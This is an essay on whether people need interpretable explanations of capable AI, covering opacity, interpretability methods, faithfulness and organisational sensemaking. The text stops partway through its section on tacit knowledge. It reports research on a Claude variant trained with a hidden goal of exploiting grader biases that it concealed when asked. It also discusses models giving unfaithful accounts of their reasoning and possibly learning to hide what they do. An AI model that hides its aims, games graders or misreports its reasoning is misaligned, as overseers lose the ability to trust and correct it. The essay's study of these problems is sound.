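# Whether humans need interpretable explanations of increasingly capable AI systems

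## What it means to explain an AI system, and who might need it

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how an AI system produces its behavior. The research field of the same name tries to supply human-readable explanations, which describe why a system did something in terms that a person with suitable training can follow. People disagree about whether anyone needs such explanations, and about whether the need grows or shrinks as the systems improve. Some of the disagreement is about what words mean. In *GFGE*, a proposal for a common framework of explanation methods, Zhong (2026) found that researchers still have no agreed definitions of "interpretability" and "explainability". The words "need" and "capable" are just as hard to define.

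AI systems can now do advanced scientific and mathematical work. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) lists among their achievements AlphaFold 2's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins and a gold-medal result for a version of Google's Gemini at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. Yet Beisbart writes that computer scientists still struggle to understand why AI systems produce the outputs they do.

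### Why a trained network is hard to read

A programmer who writes a payroll program decides each step, and a colleague can open the code and find the line that computes the tax. Engineers choose the general layout of a neural network, but nobody writes its steps. A training procedure then sets the numbers inside the network.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes the parts of a neural network. A unit $j$ takes in signals $x_i$ from other units, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$ and adds up the products. If the sum $\sum_i w_{ij}x_i$ exceeds the unit's threshold $\theta_j$, the unit sends on a signal. An input layer of units receives data such as pixel values, an output layer gives the answer, and hidden layers lie between them. Whenever the network gets a training example wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights. Each unit does a simple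 calculation, but a large network has hundreds of billions of connections. Language models, which produce text a word or a fragment at a time, develop their own strategies during this training. Those strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account of research on the company's model Claude.

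A system is opaque when the people who use it, build it or live with its decisions cannot follow its workings. A company may keep its code secret, which publishing the code would solve, or a reader may lack the technical background, which teaching would solve. Fleisher points out that neural networks are opaque even to their developers, who know how every unit works, how the units connect and which training rule set the weights, but in an important sense still don't know why the system does what it does.

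With a printout of every weight and enough time, a person could redo a network's whole calculation by hand and get the same answer. But the printout would contain no higher-level description, such as which groups of numbers stand for a debt or a face, and how the network combines them. In a separate book chapter, Beisbart (2026) counts this lack of informative higher-level descriptions among the causes of opacity. Fleisher adds that even a complete map from units to features of the world might not help much, because the features a network tracks are probably complex and look arbitrary to a human reader.

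It is unclear how much of this opacity is permanent. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to knowing the result. Opacity can therefore shrink as people learn more about the process. For years the evidence suggested that this would happen slowly, because single neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions. In one famous image model, for example, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

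In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the start-up Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles", his unit of count, have one main job, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes mixed replies. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. The two figures probably measure different things, since researchers can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them together produce a paragraph of advice.

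### Four routes to an explanation

The simplest way to make an AI system explainable is to use a model that people can read directly. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) calls this transparency and contrasts it with post-hoc explanation, which draws further information out of a model without necessarily revealing how it works. For Lipton, transparency can mean that a person could step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, that each part of the model has a plain meaning, or that the training method has provable properties. The credit-scoring company FICO chose a simple statistical model for its scores and cited interpretability as a reason.

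There seems to be little reason to prefer an opaque model when a readable one is just as accurate, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that this is often the case. It seems to be less common in vision or translation, where many developers see a clear advantage for neural networks. Models that are considered simple aren't always easy to understand, since a very long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact network. Even a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, can mislead. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes data on old age.

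Post-hoc methods leave the opaque model unchanged and build an explanation afterwards. LIME, for example, fits a small linear model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case and uses it to identify which features counted most. Other methods highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier, or point to similar past cases. Critics object that the small model computes something quite different from the original and sometimes makes different predictions, so its explanation is a rationalisation. Fleisher replies that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that deliberately misdescribe their subject. That seems right for someone who wants the gist of how a lender's model treats income, but it's less comforting to an applicant for whom the two models give different predictions.

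Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations to find what causes its behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a stand-in for parts of the model, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the features affected one another. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered Austin, apparently using features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California, it answered Sacramento.

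The interference provides evidence about causes, which a highlighted picture can't. At the time, the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and a person needed hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words.

Finally, a language model can write its own account. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. A user can also ask for reasons afterwards, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why that is risky. The model produces this self-explanation in a further computation that starts from the answer already given, and nothing guarantees that this computation involves whatever produced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can influence it. Whether it does in a given case must be tested, and the evidence on that belongs with the question of systems whose aims are in doubt.

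### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

A faithful explanation reports what actually caused the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and complained that researchers kept conflating the two.

A model's explanation of its answer can differ from the computation that produced it. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation and found two parallel paths that together determined the answer. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other found only the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying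 the 1 and adding the tens.

The arithmetic in that reply is correct, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it, but the model didn't get the answer that way. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums by a different process, the adjustment of its weights.

Whether the false account matters depends on what someone needs it for. It is enough for someone who only wants to check that 95 is right, because they can follow the carried 1 and confirm it. It doesn't help someone predict which sums the model will get wrong, and an engineer who tried to repair the carrying step would be looking for a mechanism that the tracing did not reveal.

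People do something similar. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts a 2005 experiment in which participants chose a face and experimenters then switched it for another. Many participants didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing the face they hadn't picked.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for example, a judge relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the stated reasons for the real ones. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model wouldn't need it. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task, because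 they would distrust the model when they saw punctuation highlighted, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

Explanations simplify and so lose information, which means none is likely to be wholly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Measuring faithfulness is still an unsolved problem. The available tests rest on different assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and models.

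### Who asks, and what for

When a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, the developer wants to know why it makes a certain kind of mistake, and the loan officer wants to know whether to accept its recommendation. A manager has to judge what the system can be relied on for and whether it complies with the law. A regulator wants to audit it for fairness. A rejected applicant wants grounds to contest the decision or a way to do better next time. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, groups audiences in much the same way.

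One explanation will rarely suit everyone who needs one. Zhong stresses that two people can interpret the same display differently, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that engineers and managers also use explanations to justify outputs to customers and clients. An explanation first produced for debugging can therefore end up in a letter to an applicant.

Different audiences can want explanations for the same purposes. They may use an explanation to check an output, repair the system or justify a decision. An explanation may also help with sense-making, the process by which members of an organisation build a shared account of what is going on so that they can act together. It may also teach people something, as when scientists probe a model for hypotheses to test, though some of what a model can do may be hard to put into words.

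Convincing explanations are easiest to confuse with faithful ones when they are used to justify decisions, and the confusion does the most harm there. Lipton points to hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes persuasiveness as an incentive of the explainer and treats pursuing it in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

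### What "need" and "capable" can mean

Saying that people need an explanation may mean that they can't achieve their purpose without one, that an explanation would only help, or that someone is owed one whether or not it improves any decision.

Different evidence bears on each claim. A single case of people managing well without explanations refutes the claim that explanations are always indispensable for that purpose. AlphaFold 2 looks like such a case. Beisbart thinks its track record justifies believing its next prediction. Lipton argues more generally that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, sufficient accuracy should earn it and interpretability "would serve no purpose". Learning whether explanations help requires comparing people who have them with people who don't. Neither kind of evidence settles whether explanations are owed, because a bank that owes someone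 an explanation can't meet that obligation by quoting its error rate. Fleisher argues that reducing opacity may be a moral obligation if people have a right to an explanation, as some read European data-protection law, or if those who use AI owe a justification to the people it affects.

"Capable" covers at least four things, and the first is accuracy on cases like those the system was trained on. That accuracy doesn't guarantee reliability under new conditions. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, presumably because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have withdrawn the care that made the prediction true. The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly warns, in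 a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

Biologists can compare predicted protein structures with measured ones, but a general-purpose system handles a wide range of requests, including some for which nobody has compiled a record of correct answers.

Explanations may also be needed to check whether a system has the aims its developers intended. Anthropic describes a variant of Claude that researchers trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the automated graders used in training. The model tended not to disclose this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found traces of it in the model's internal features. High accuracy is weak evidence that a system has the intended aims, because a system with the wrong aim still gives right answers whenever they serve that aim. Greater skill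 might only make the wrong aim harder to detect.

An argument about one of these kinds of capability may therefore not apply to another. If the bank's model becomes more accurate, the loan officer may have less reason to examine the basis for each recommendation, but the rejected applicant's claim to an explanation is just as strong. So for each purpose and each kind of capability, we have to ask whether the need for human-readable explanations rises, falls or stays the same as that capability grows.

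## The argument that organisations need explanations to make sense of AI

When a tax office, hospital or police force adopts an AI system, its staff have to make sense of the outputs as well as accept or reject them. This sense-making involves telling colleagues what an output means, fitting it to what they already know and agreeing on what to do. The need for it is perhaps the broadest argument for interpretability, because it applies to everyone whose work involves the system as well as the person using it.

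The idea of sense-making comes mainly from Karl Weick (1936–2026), a scholar of organisations at the University of Michigan. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (2005), in *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking*, describe it as turning circumstances into a situation that people comprehend "explicitly in words" and can use as a basis for action. It comes before decision-making. A manager choosing between two suppliers already knows what the question is, whereas people who don't yet know what is going on have nothing to decide.

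### Weick and the Mann Gulch fire

Weick's best-known example is a forest fire in Montana. On 5 August 1949, 15 smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute into remote country) landed near a small fire in Mann Gulch that a ranger had been fighting alone. Their radio smashed on landing. The crew and the spotters on the plane expected the fire to be under control by ten the next morning, which made it a "10:00 fire" in the crew's slang.

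About an hour and a half after the landing, the foreman, Wagner Dodge, saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was 200 yards away and coming towards them. He turned the men uphill and told them to drop their tools. Then he lit a second fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down where it had burned, but nobody did. Dodge survived in the ashes of his escape fire, two men got through a crevice in the ridge, and the other 13 died.

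In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) argues that the crew stopped understanding events as their organisation broke down, and that each problem made the other worse. The flames looked intense, but one man was taking photographs and Dodge had been eating his supper, so the others concluded that the fire couldn't be serious. Dodge had also sent his deputy to the front of the line, which left nobody at the back to repeat orders and check that people understood them. When Dodge later gave the order that would have saved them, the men thought he had "gone nuts".

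Weick's 1995 book *Sensemaking in Organizations* lists seven properties of sense-making, and the fire illustrates most of them. People interpret events through their sense of who they are, and firefighters without tools were no longer sure who they were. People understand what they have done by looking back on it. Their actions create part of the situation they then have to interpret, as Dodge's fire did. They take their lead from others, they can't stop events while they think, and they build a large picture from a few cues, such as a colleague with a camera.

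The last property is that plausibility drives the process more than accuracy does. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022), which applies Weick's theory to interpretability, summarises his reasons: people have too much information to take in, the situation changes while they deliberate, and they can't tell whether they were right until they have acted. In Weick's view, they need a good story that fits the facts they have noticed, is coherent and makes sense to others.

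### Six premises

The argument below is a reconstruction from several authors, and some of them would probably reject its conclusion.

1. Organisations act well only if their members share an account of what is happening and why.
2. AI takes over decisions on which such accounts depend.
3. The account must include why the system acted, beyond how often it is right.
4. People can put what the system knows into a readable form.
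5. Interpretability tools can supply that form faithfully.
6. People will remain the ones who must make sense of events.

Therefore interpretability tools will stay essential however capable AI becomes.

Premise 1 is Weick's. The clearest support for premise 2 is *Please Explain* (Hafermalz and Huysman, 2021), an essay on what organisation research could add to work on explainable AI. Kaur and colleagues support premise 3 with the example of a doctor who must tell a patient why she did or didn't follow a predicted diagnosis. *Critical Engagement* (2025) reaches a similar view of medical AI, arguing that practitioners improve their own judgement by engaging critically with how a model reached its recommendation.

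Premise 4 is close to a definition of explainability that *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier work, as an algorithm's ability "to be codified and understood at least by some party". Premise 5 was the hope behind a large research programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop explainable models that performed nearly as well as opaque ones. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defends something like premise 6 when it urges companies to keep "the organization in the loop".

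Kaur and colleagues accept Weick's theory, but the conclusion they draw from it is awkward for this argument. They conclude that current interpretability tools will always fall short, because their designers try to improve the explanation and neglect the people who receive it.

Premise 3 fails if a good track record can replace reasons, premise 4 fails if much of a model's skill is hard to put into words, and premise 6 fails if machines can do the interpreting. Each of these is a large dispute of its own. Premises 1, 2 and 5 are easier to test against what organisations have done.

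The argument also doesn't establish that interpretability tools are essential. Even if they can supply a faithful account, organisations may be able to make sense of AI without them.

### Do organisations need a shared account?

The evidence from Mann Gulch is weaker than its fame suggests. Weick relied on *Young Men and Fire* by Norman Maclean, who began gathering documents in 1976, 27 years after the fire. Maclean interviewed the two living survivors, walked the ground with them and checked their memories against physical traces. Weick's theory is about the time before they reached safety, which they remembered less well than the time after. In 1951, an investigator had also persuaded both men to change their testimony about the timing. Weick inferred what the dead men thought. *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a post on a blog critical of this literature, raises the concern that a great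 deal of theory and management advice rests on an analysis that may be wrong.

The Forest Service's board of review thought that the men would have lived if they had heeded Dodge. To do that, they only had to trust him enough to lie down, even if they didn't share his account of the fire. Weick could answer that they lost this trust because the organisation had collapsed, and that relative strangers under a foreman they hardly knew had little else to base it on. This seems plausible, but it makes a shared account one way of getting people to act together, alongside authority and earned trust.

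In his later work, Weick himself requires less than premise 1 does. In *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, Weick (2020) says that colleagues' understandings need only overlap enough to be "sufficient for coordinated action". He also praises a firefighting protocol that requires lookouts, communication, at least two escape routes and safety zones. The lookouts and communication help a crew that understands its fire, and the escape routes and safety zones let the crew act well even if its account of the fire turns out to be wrong.

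Research on sense-making has also relied on disasters. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020), for example, examines the 2013 Arizona fire that killed 19 firefighters. Studies that start from a disaster can't measure how often crews without a shared account come home safely. The "only if" in premise 1 is therefore too strong. A defensible version would be that people who must coordinate when something unexpected happens usually do better with an overlapping account that they are ready to doubt.

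### What AI takes over

Hafermalz and Huysman compare older, rule-based software to a bureaucracy, where officials write down the rules before they decide anything and can look them up when someone complains. They compare a trained network to a fast-growing start-up, where it's hard to say how a critical decision came about or who made it. A company that replaces a rulebook with a trained model can therefore lose its shared account of how it makes decisions, even if every decision stays the same.

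People often hand over decisions without losing anything they care about. Hafermalz and Huysman point out that nobody using Google Maps wonders why they should turn right in 200 metres. Not knowing the reason for a decision matters when other people have to plan around it, answer for it or fix it.

In the organisations that researchers have studied closely, AI has mostly advised people. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues followed three projects whose designers all meant the AI to inform experts, not replace them. AI came closest to taking over the experts' work at a multinational conglomerate, where hundreds of safety professionals used to read the written policies of about 80,000 new contractors a year. Software now makes the first assessment, and a person decides whether to accept it. Ride-hailing drivers have less say, since software sets their routes, ratings and pay.

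Some experts want to hand more work to AI. In July 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued for clearly separating the work of AI from that of radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes the three arrangements they propose. In one, AI may handle routine cases alone while radiologists take the ambiguous or critical ones.

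So premise 2 is true of some work and only partly true of the rest. The need for explanations may not grow as organisations hand work over to AI more completely. A radiologist who combines a tool's reading of a scan with her own has to make sense of every disagreement. If the tool handles routine scans alone, nobody has to do that for each scan, but someone still has to understand how the hospital separates routine scans from difficult ones.

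### Where the explanations came from

Premise 5 is that tools can supply faithful explanations. Field studies can't settle this directly, because the researchers watched people at work and didn't inspect the networks. But the studies show that staff seldom got the explanations they used from inside the model.

The Dutch police are an extreme case. *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) draws on a 31-month ethnography, a study based on observing people at work, of how the force introduced a learning algorithm to predict crime incidents. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman) also reports that a new occupation, the "intelligence officer", emerged after the police began using such predictions. Part of these officers' job was to translate the algorithm's output for police managers.

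The officers couldn't see why the algorithm made a given prediction either. At first they passed the predictions on, then they began to interpret them, and eventually they chose which ones to present and substituted their own judgement for others. The managers got an account they could understand, but that account, and eventually some of the predictions, came from the officers.

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied diagnostic radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital who used AI tools to help assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first opinion and came with no reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Only those working on lung cancer regularly took the results into account in their final judgements.

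When the tool disagreed with them, they went back to the CT scan and looked for what might have prompted its result. According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, they learned from this and treated patients more accurately. The other two departments got little from their tools. The study supports the claim that opacity causes problems, but the remedy that worked was re-examining the scan. An explanation reached this way may be right about the patient but wrong about how the model produced its result.

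The three projects that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied themselves are more recent, and the project teams had planned for explanations from the start. Besides the contractor software, the researchers studied a state revenue agency's system for spotting people likely to fall behind on land tax and a hospital's system for spotting emergency patients at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They interviewed 11 people in 15 sessions between 2019 and 2022. Most were developers, designers and managers, and none was a triage nurse, so the reports that staff came to accept the systems come largely from people with a stake in saying so.

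Early in the projects, nearly all the explanations came from people talking to each other. Tax officers taught the data scientists what a late payment means, and the data scientists taught the officers that a 90% probability of debt does not justify sending letters automatically. Explanations from the AI systems became important later, once staff were using the systems daily.

The tax system shows how incomplete such explanations can be. It combines a neural network with a random forest, a method that pools many simple decision trees. The team's data scientist admitted that the network was hard to explain, but the forest let the team show which factors counted most. The on-screen reasons for a taxpayer's risk score could therefore leave out the network's contribution. If the network pushed someone into the red zone, the officer on the phone might give them reasons that had little to do with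 their score.

The tax agency still learned useful things. Many people who had once been on interest-free payment plans later missed their deadlines, apparently because they thought the plan still applied. The agency also found that some customers under 35 hadn't updated their postal addresses. It switched that age group from letters to email, and more of them paid on time. A pattern in the records led to these ideas, but staff presumably worked out for themselves what the taxpayers believed.

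At the conglomerate, the software highlighted the smallest set of words in a contractor's document behind each assessment. The compliance manager had written the assessment criteria and was confident of applying them well. In a blind test of an early prototype, the manager disputed one of its results, was shown the passage and conceded the mistake. This is a benefit, but it hardly depends on whether the explanation is faithful to the model, because a reviewer can check whether the passage meets the safety standard without knowing anything about the model.

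The hospital team considered running linear approximations on top of any opaque model that performed much better than a transparent one, which raises the familiar worry that the approximation may diverge from the model. The team's most surprising discovery, made without any tool, was that nurses were too busy to follow the official procedure of walking round the waiting room to watch for changes in patients.

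Herrmann's 2026 chapter describes a similar division of labour in predictive maintenance, where companies use AI to forecast which machines will need repair. From two case studies he derives ten patterns for organising the work, in which specialists interpret the output together, adapt their workflows and refine the rules for improving the system. He thinks the effort is more worthwhile for companies that want continuous improvement. Companies can avoid much of this effort by using only systems with proven high reliability.

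In these cases, people filled most of the gap that premise 5 assigns to tools. Where tools did help, staff could usually check the result against a document, a scan or a payment record. This counts against the word "essential" in the conclusion. Faithful tools may still be possible, since none of these teams is reported to have used methods that trace a network's internal features, which in 2025 were still far too slow for a call-centre worker to use.

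### When a plausible story is enough

Weick's own theory poses a problem for the argument. If people need only a plausible story to act together, then the word "faithfully" in premise 5 is unnecessary. A tool that produced convincing but invented explanations would serve an organisation just as well and would probably be cheaper to build. The police officers' translations already come close to this, since the officers gave managers something they could understand without having access to the algorithm's reasons themselves.

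Even faithful explanations have this problem, because people can turn them into false stories. Kaur and colleagues imagine a radiologist using AI to look for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A map of the image shows which areas counted most towards the result. Some are in the lungs, but others are markings and edges that vary with how staff took the picture. Researchers have found real COVID-19 models relying on this kind of shortcut. The radiologist may see the highlighted lungs and look no further. Or she may notice the edges and, looking for a sensible story, suppose that the patient was coughing and couldn't keep still. Either way, she misses the evidence on the map that the AI is using a shortcut.

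The scene is invented. It illustrates a hypothesis Kaur and colleagues draw from Weick, that people who have a plausible explanation rarely look for an accurate one. They cite user studies to support it. Measuring how often explanations make people accept wrong outputs requires decision experiments.

A defender of the argument can reply that false accounts fail when conditions change. The "10:00 fire" story worked well enough for about an hour and a half, while the crew collected their supplies, ate and set off. Once the fire crossed the gulch, it no longer helped them decide what to do, and they had minutes to find a better one. Similarly, a model that relies on markings at the edge of an X-ray will do well wherever those markings go with the disease. A radiologist who knows about the shortcut can predict trouble when the hospital changes its equipment, while one who believes the coughing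 story can't.

Weick would probably agree. He concluded from Mann Gulch that "positive illusions" can kill people, and in his 2020 essay he recalls how anomalies in the space shuttle's performance came to seem routine before the *Challenger* disaster. He wanted people to believe and doubt their accounts at the same time. In *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, Butcher quotes Sally Maitlis, an organisation scholar at Oxford, who says that people need plausible accounts to keep acting, but that the accounts "must remain open to revision".

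The reply shows that truth matters to sense-making over time, but not that the truth has to come from inside the model. Dodge realised that the crew's story was wrong when he saw flames where there should have been none, and a hospital can watch its error rate after it changes equipment. Kaur and colleagues borrow several ideas of this kind from organisations that avoid catastrophe in dangerous work, such as air traffic control and nuclear power plants. Nobody needs to know how the network computes its answer for software to show a doctor similar cases that had different diagnoses, or to ask each member of the care team to review a case alone before they discuss it.

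A faithful account of the model can also leave out the change that matters. Kaur and colleagues describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was built on mostly American data and ran into trouble in Thailand. Many clinics there had no dedicated room for photographing eyes, so image quality varied. Patients used to waiting weeks for results might also get a same-day referral to a distant city without having budgeted for the trip. An account of the network might have revealed the problem with image quality, but not the problem with referrals.

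Faithful explanations are therefore most valuable where a failure would do serious harm and evidence from outcomes would come too late to prevent it. Greater capability seems to lower their value in one way and raise it in another. When a system copes better with new conditions, people will discover less often that their explanation of it is false, so they will need the true one less often. But they will also have longer to build procedures and habits on the false explanation before it fails.

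### Who the explanation is for, and when it comes

Hafermalz and Huysman ask three questions that help determine when plausibility is enough: who uses an explanation, for what purpose, and at what stage of a process. They compared DARPA's plans with the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. DARPA's plans assumed a single generic user with a task, while the guidelines dealt with society at large. Neither dealt much with people who work together.

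The purpose of an explanation matters most. If managers want staff to accept a new system, a comforting story will do, though Hafermalz and Huysman mention the risk of "ethics-washing". If a recruiter wants to learn from a system why one candidate looks better than another, a false explanation will teach her a false rule, which she may keep using after the company drops the software. Colleagues rarely demand full reports from each other. They ask questions when something looks odd and keep asking until they are satisfied, so Hafermalz and Huysman suggest explanations that users can open layer by layer.

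Premise 1 refers to "members" as though they all wanted the same account of the AI, but users' interests can differ. A radiologist may wonder what she gains from explanations by a system that could replace her, and a driver who learns why an app cut his pay may have no way to contest it. Herrmann likewise describes organisations as divided by competition between departments. In such organisations, agreement on one account of what the AI is doing may only mean that somebody had the power to impose it.

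When people receive an explanation also matters. Before the tax officers used their system, they received a general account of it from people who could answer follow-up questions. Afterwards, they read the reasons for individual cases on a screen. The general account helps people decide what to use a system for, while the later reasons help them deal with a result they already have. People are probably most tempted to accept any explanation that sounds sensible at that later stage.

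Demanding explanations can also change the explanations people get. Hafermalz and Huysman draw on accountability research which found that people who must explain themselves give reasons they expect the questioner to accept, whether or not those reasons guided them. They ask whether AI systems that learn to produce rationalisations people approve of will also become better at concealing what they do. If so, an organisation that rewards its systems for explanations its staff find sensible could get explanations that are easier to share but less true.

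## What can be written down and what cannot

An organisation can share an account of what its AI system does only if somebody can put that account into words. The argument from sense-making therefore depends on people being able to express whatever a capable system has learned in sentences, rules or diagrams. People often can't do this with their own skills, and scholars were debating why long before neural networks became common.

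### Polanyi's cyclist

Codifiable knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words, rules, formulas or diagrams and pass on in that form, like a recipe or a tax table. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they can do but can't fully state. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with skills such as cycling. A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or the wrong idea, and still ride well.

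Polanyi's explanation is that people can report what they attend to but are vague or ignorant about what they merely rely on. A batsman, for example, attends to the ball and relies on his feel for the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses the stroke. Polanyi thought that someone who managed to focus entirely on the parts of a skill would be unable to perform it.

Recognition works in much the same way. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only when he saw a film of the man walking.

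Polanyi also describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McLeary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some of them with an electric shock. The participants came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables these were, they got them wrong. They gave a false account of something they reliably knew, rather like the language model that added correctly and then described a method it hadn't used.

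Some of this knowledge can still become explicit. Motion studies identify some of the movements in a skill, which can help with training. But the pupil always has to discover the knack that the teacher couldn't describe. Polanyi therefore held that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, just as using a map depends on being able to read it.

### Nonaka's four conversions

The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka based a theory of innovation on conversions between tacit and explicit knowledge. Kimble describes the four types in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. In socialisation, an apprentice picks up tacit knowledge by working beside an expert. In externalisation, someone puts tacit knowledge into a form that others can use. Combination merges pieces of explicit knowledge, and in internalisation people practise what they have read until it becomes a skill. The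 cycle then repeats and can spread from one person to a team, a company and other companies.

A readable explanation of an AI system would be a kind of externalisation. Kimble objects that Nonaka treats tacit and explicit knowledge as separate and convertible into each other, whereas Polanyi thought that every act of knowing involves both. Nonaka later described them as ends of a continuum. If Nonaka is right, getting knowledge out of a network is mainly a technical problem, but on Polanyi's view even a perfect explanation will only work for readers who already have the skill to use it.

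### Too expensive or impossible?

*The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) argues that economists had started calling far too much knowledge tacit. Kimble explains that the argument depends on whether a group has a "codebook", an agreed set of terms and rules for reading its messages. The paper separates knowledge that people have articulated, knowledge they could articulate but haven't, and knowledge they can't articulate. It sets the last kind aside as "not very interesting", because economists can't weigh the costs and benefits of something that can't be done.

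They also think that outsiders easily mistake knowledge that can be put into words for knowledge that can't. A research group may know its textbook so well that nobody opens it, and a visitor who sees them working without instructions will assume their skill can't be written down. The codebook exists, but it is "displaced". Other groups have never written a codebook, often because everyone agrees on what to do and they have had no need to spell it out, though a dispute may lead them to do so.

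Whether anyone then writes the codebook depends on how much work it takes. People have to invent the concepts, agree on terms, write everything down and keep it current. This work is most worthwhile when the subject changes little, as with a physical process, and least worthwhile when it consists of shifting relationships between people.

Experts may also be reluctant to hand over their knowledge. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 professionals did simulated work tasks, and a language model turned their work into a reusable guide. Participants were less likely to authorise its reuse by AI systems than by human professionals.

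Critics of Cowan and his co-authors think that cost isn't the only obstacle to writing knowledge down. Paul Duguid, whom Kimble cites, points out that a codebook must either explain itself or be explained by another codebook, and neither can go on forever. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, distinguish knowing facts about the world from having a skill. They add that knowledge loses some of its original character when people codify it, and that codifying it isn't always progress.

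The sociologist Harry Collins separates the bodily skill of balancing on a bicycle from the collective knowledge of how to ride it in traffic. According to a passage on this distinction in the blog Knowledge Problem (2010), the unspoken conventions of traffic vary from place to place, defy detailed description and are "unknowable to any entity but humans". The last claim now looks wrong, since driverless taxis work in city traffic. But the taxis don't refute the claim about description, because their developers relied heavily on recorded driving, from which a machine can pick up conventions that nobody has written down.

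The two camps are partly answering different questions. *To Know is to Be* (Bartholomaei, 2005) reports a similar confusion in management research, where some writers call knowledge tacit because it is hard to articulate and others because nobody has articulated it yet. A physicist can write equations for a balanced bicycle, but no one will learn to ride from them. Cowan and his co-authors can count the equations as a success, while their critics can object that the reader still can't ride.

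The equations would be enough for many uses of interpretability. An inspector who wants to know whether a model relies on hospital equipment markings doesn't need the model's skill at reading X-rays. The objection about skills is much stronger when people hope to learn from the system.

### Reading a network's weights

It is odd to call a neural network tacit, because its weights are a complete record of it and it performs no worse when engineers study them. But the engineers lack the codebook they need to interpret the weights, and what a network has learned can still fall into any of three categories.

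Some of what a language model learns is already written down. A model that gives the boiling point of ethanol learned it from its training text, and a person can look the figure up without studying the network.

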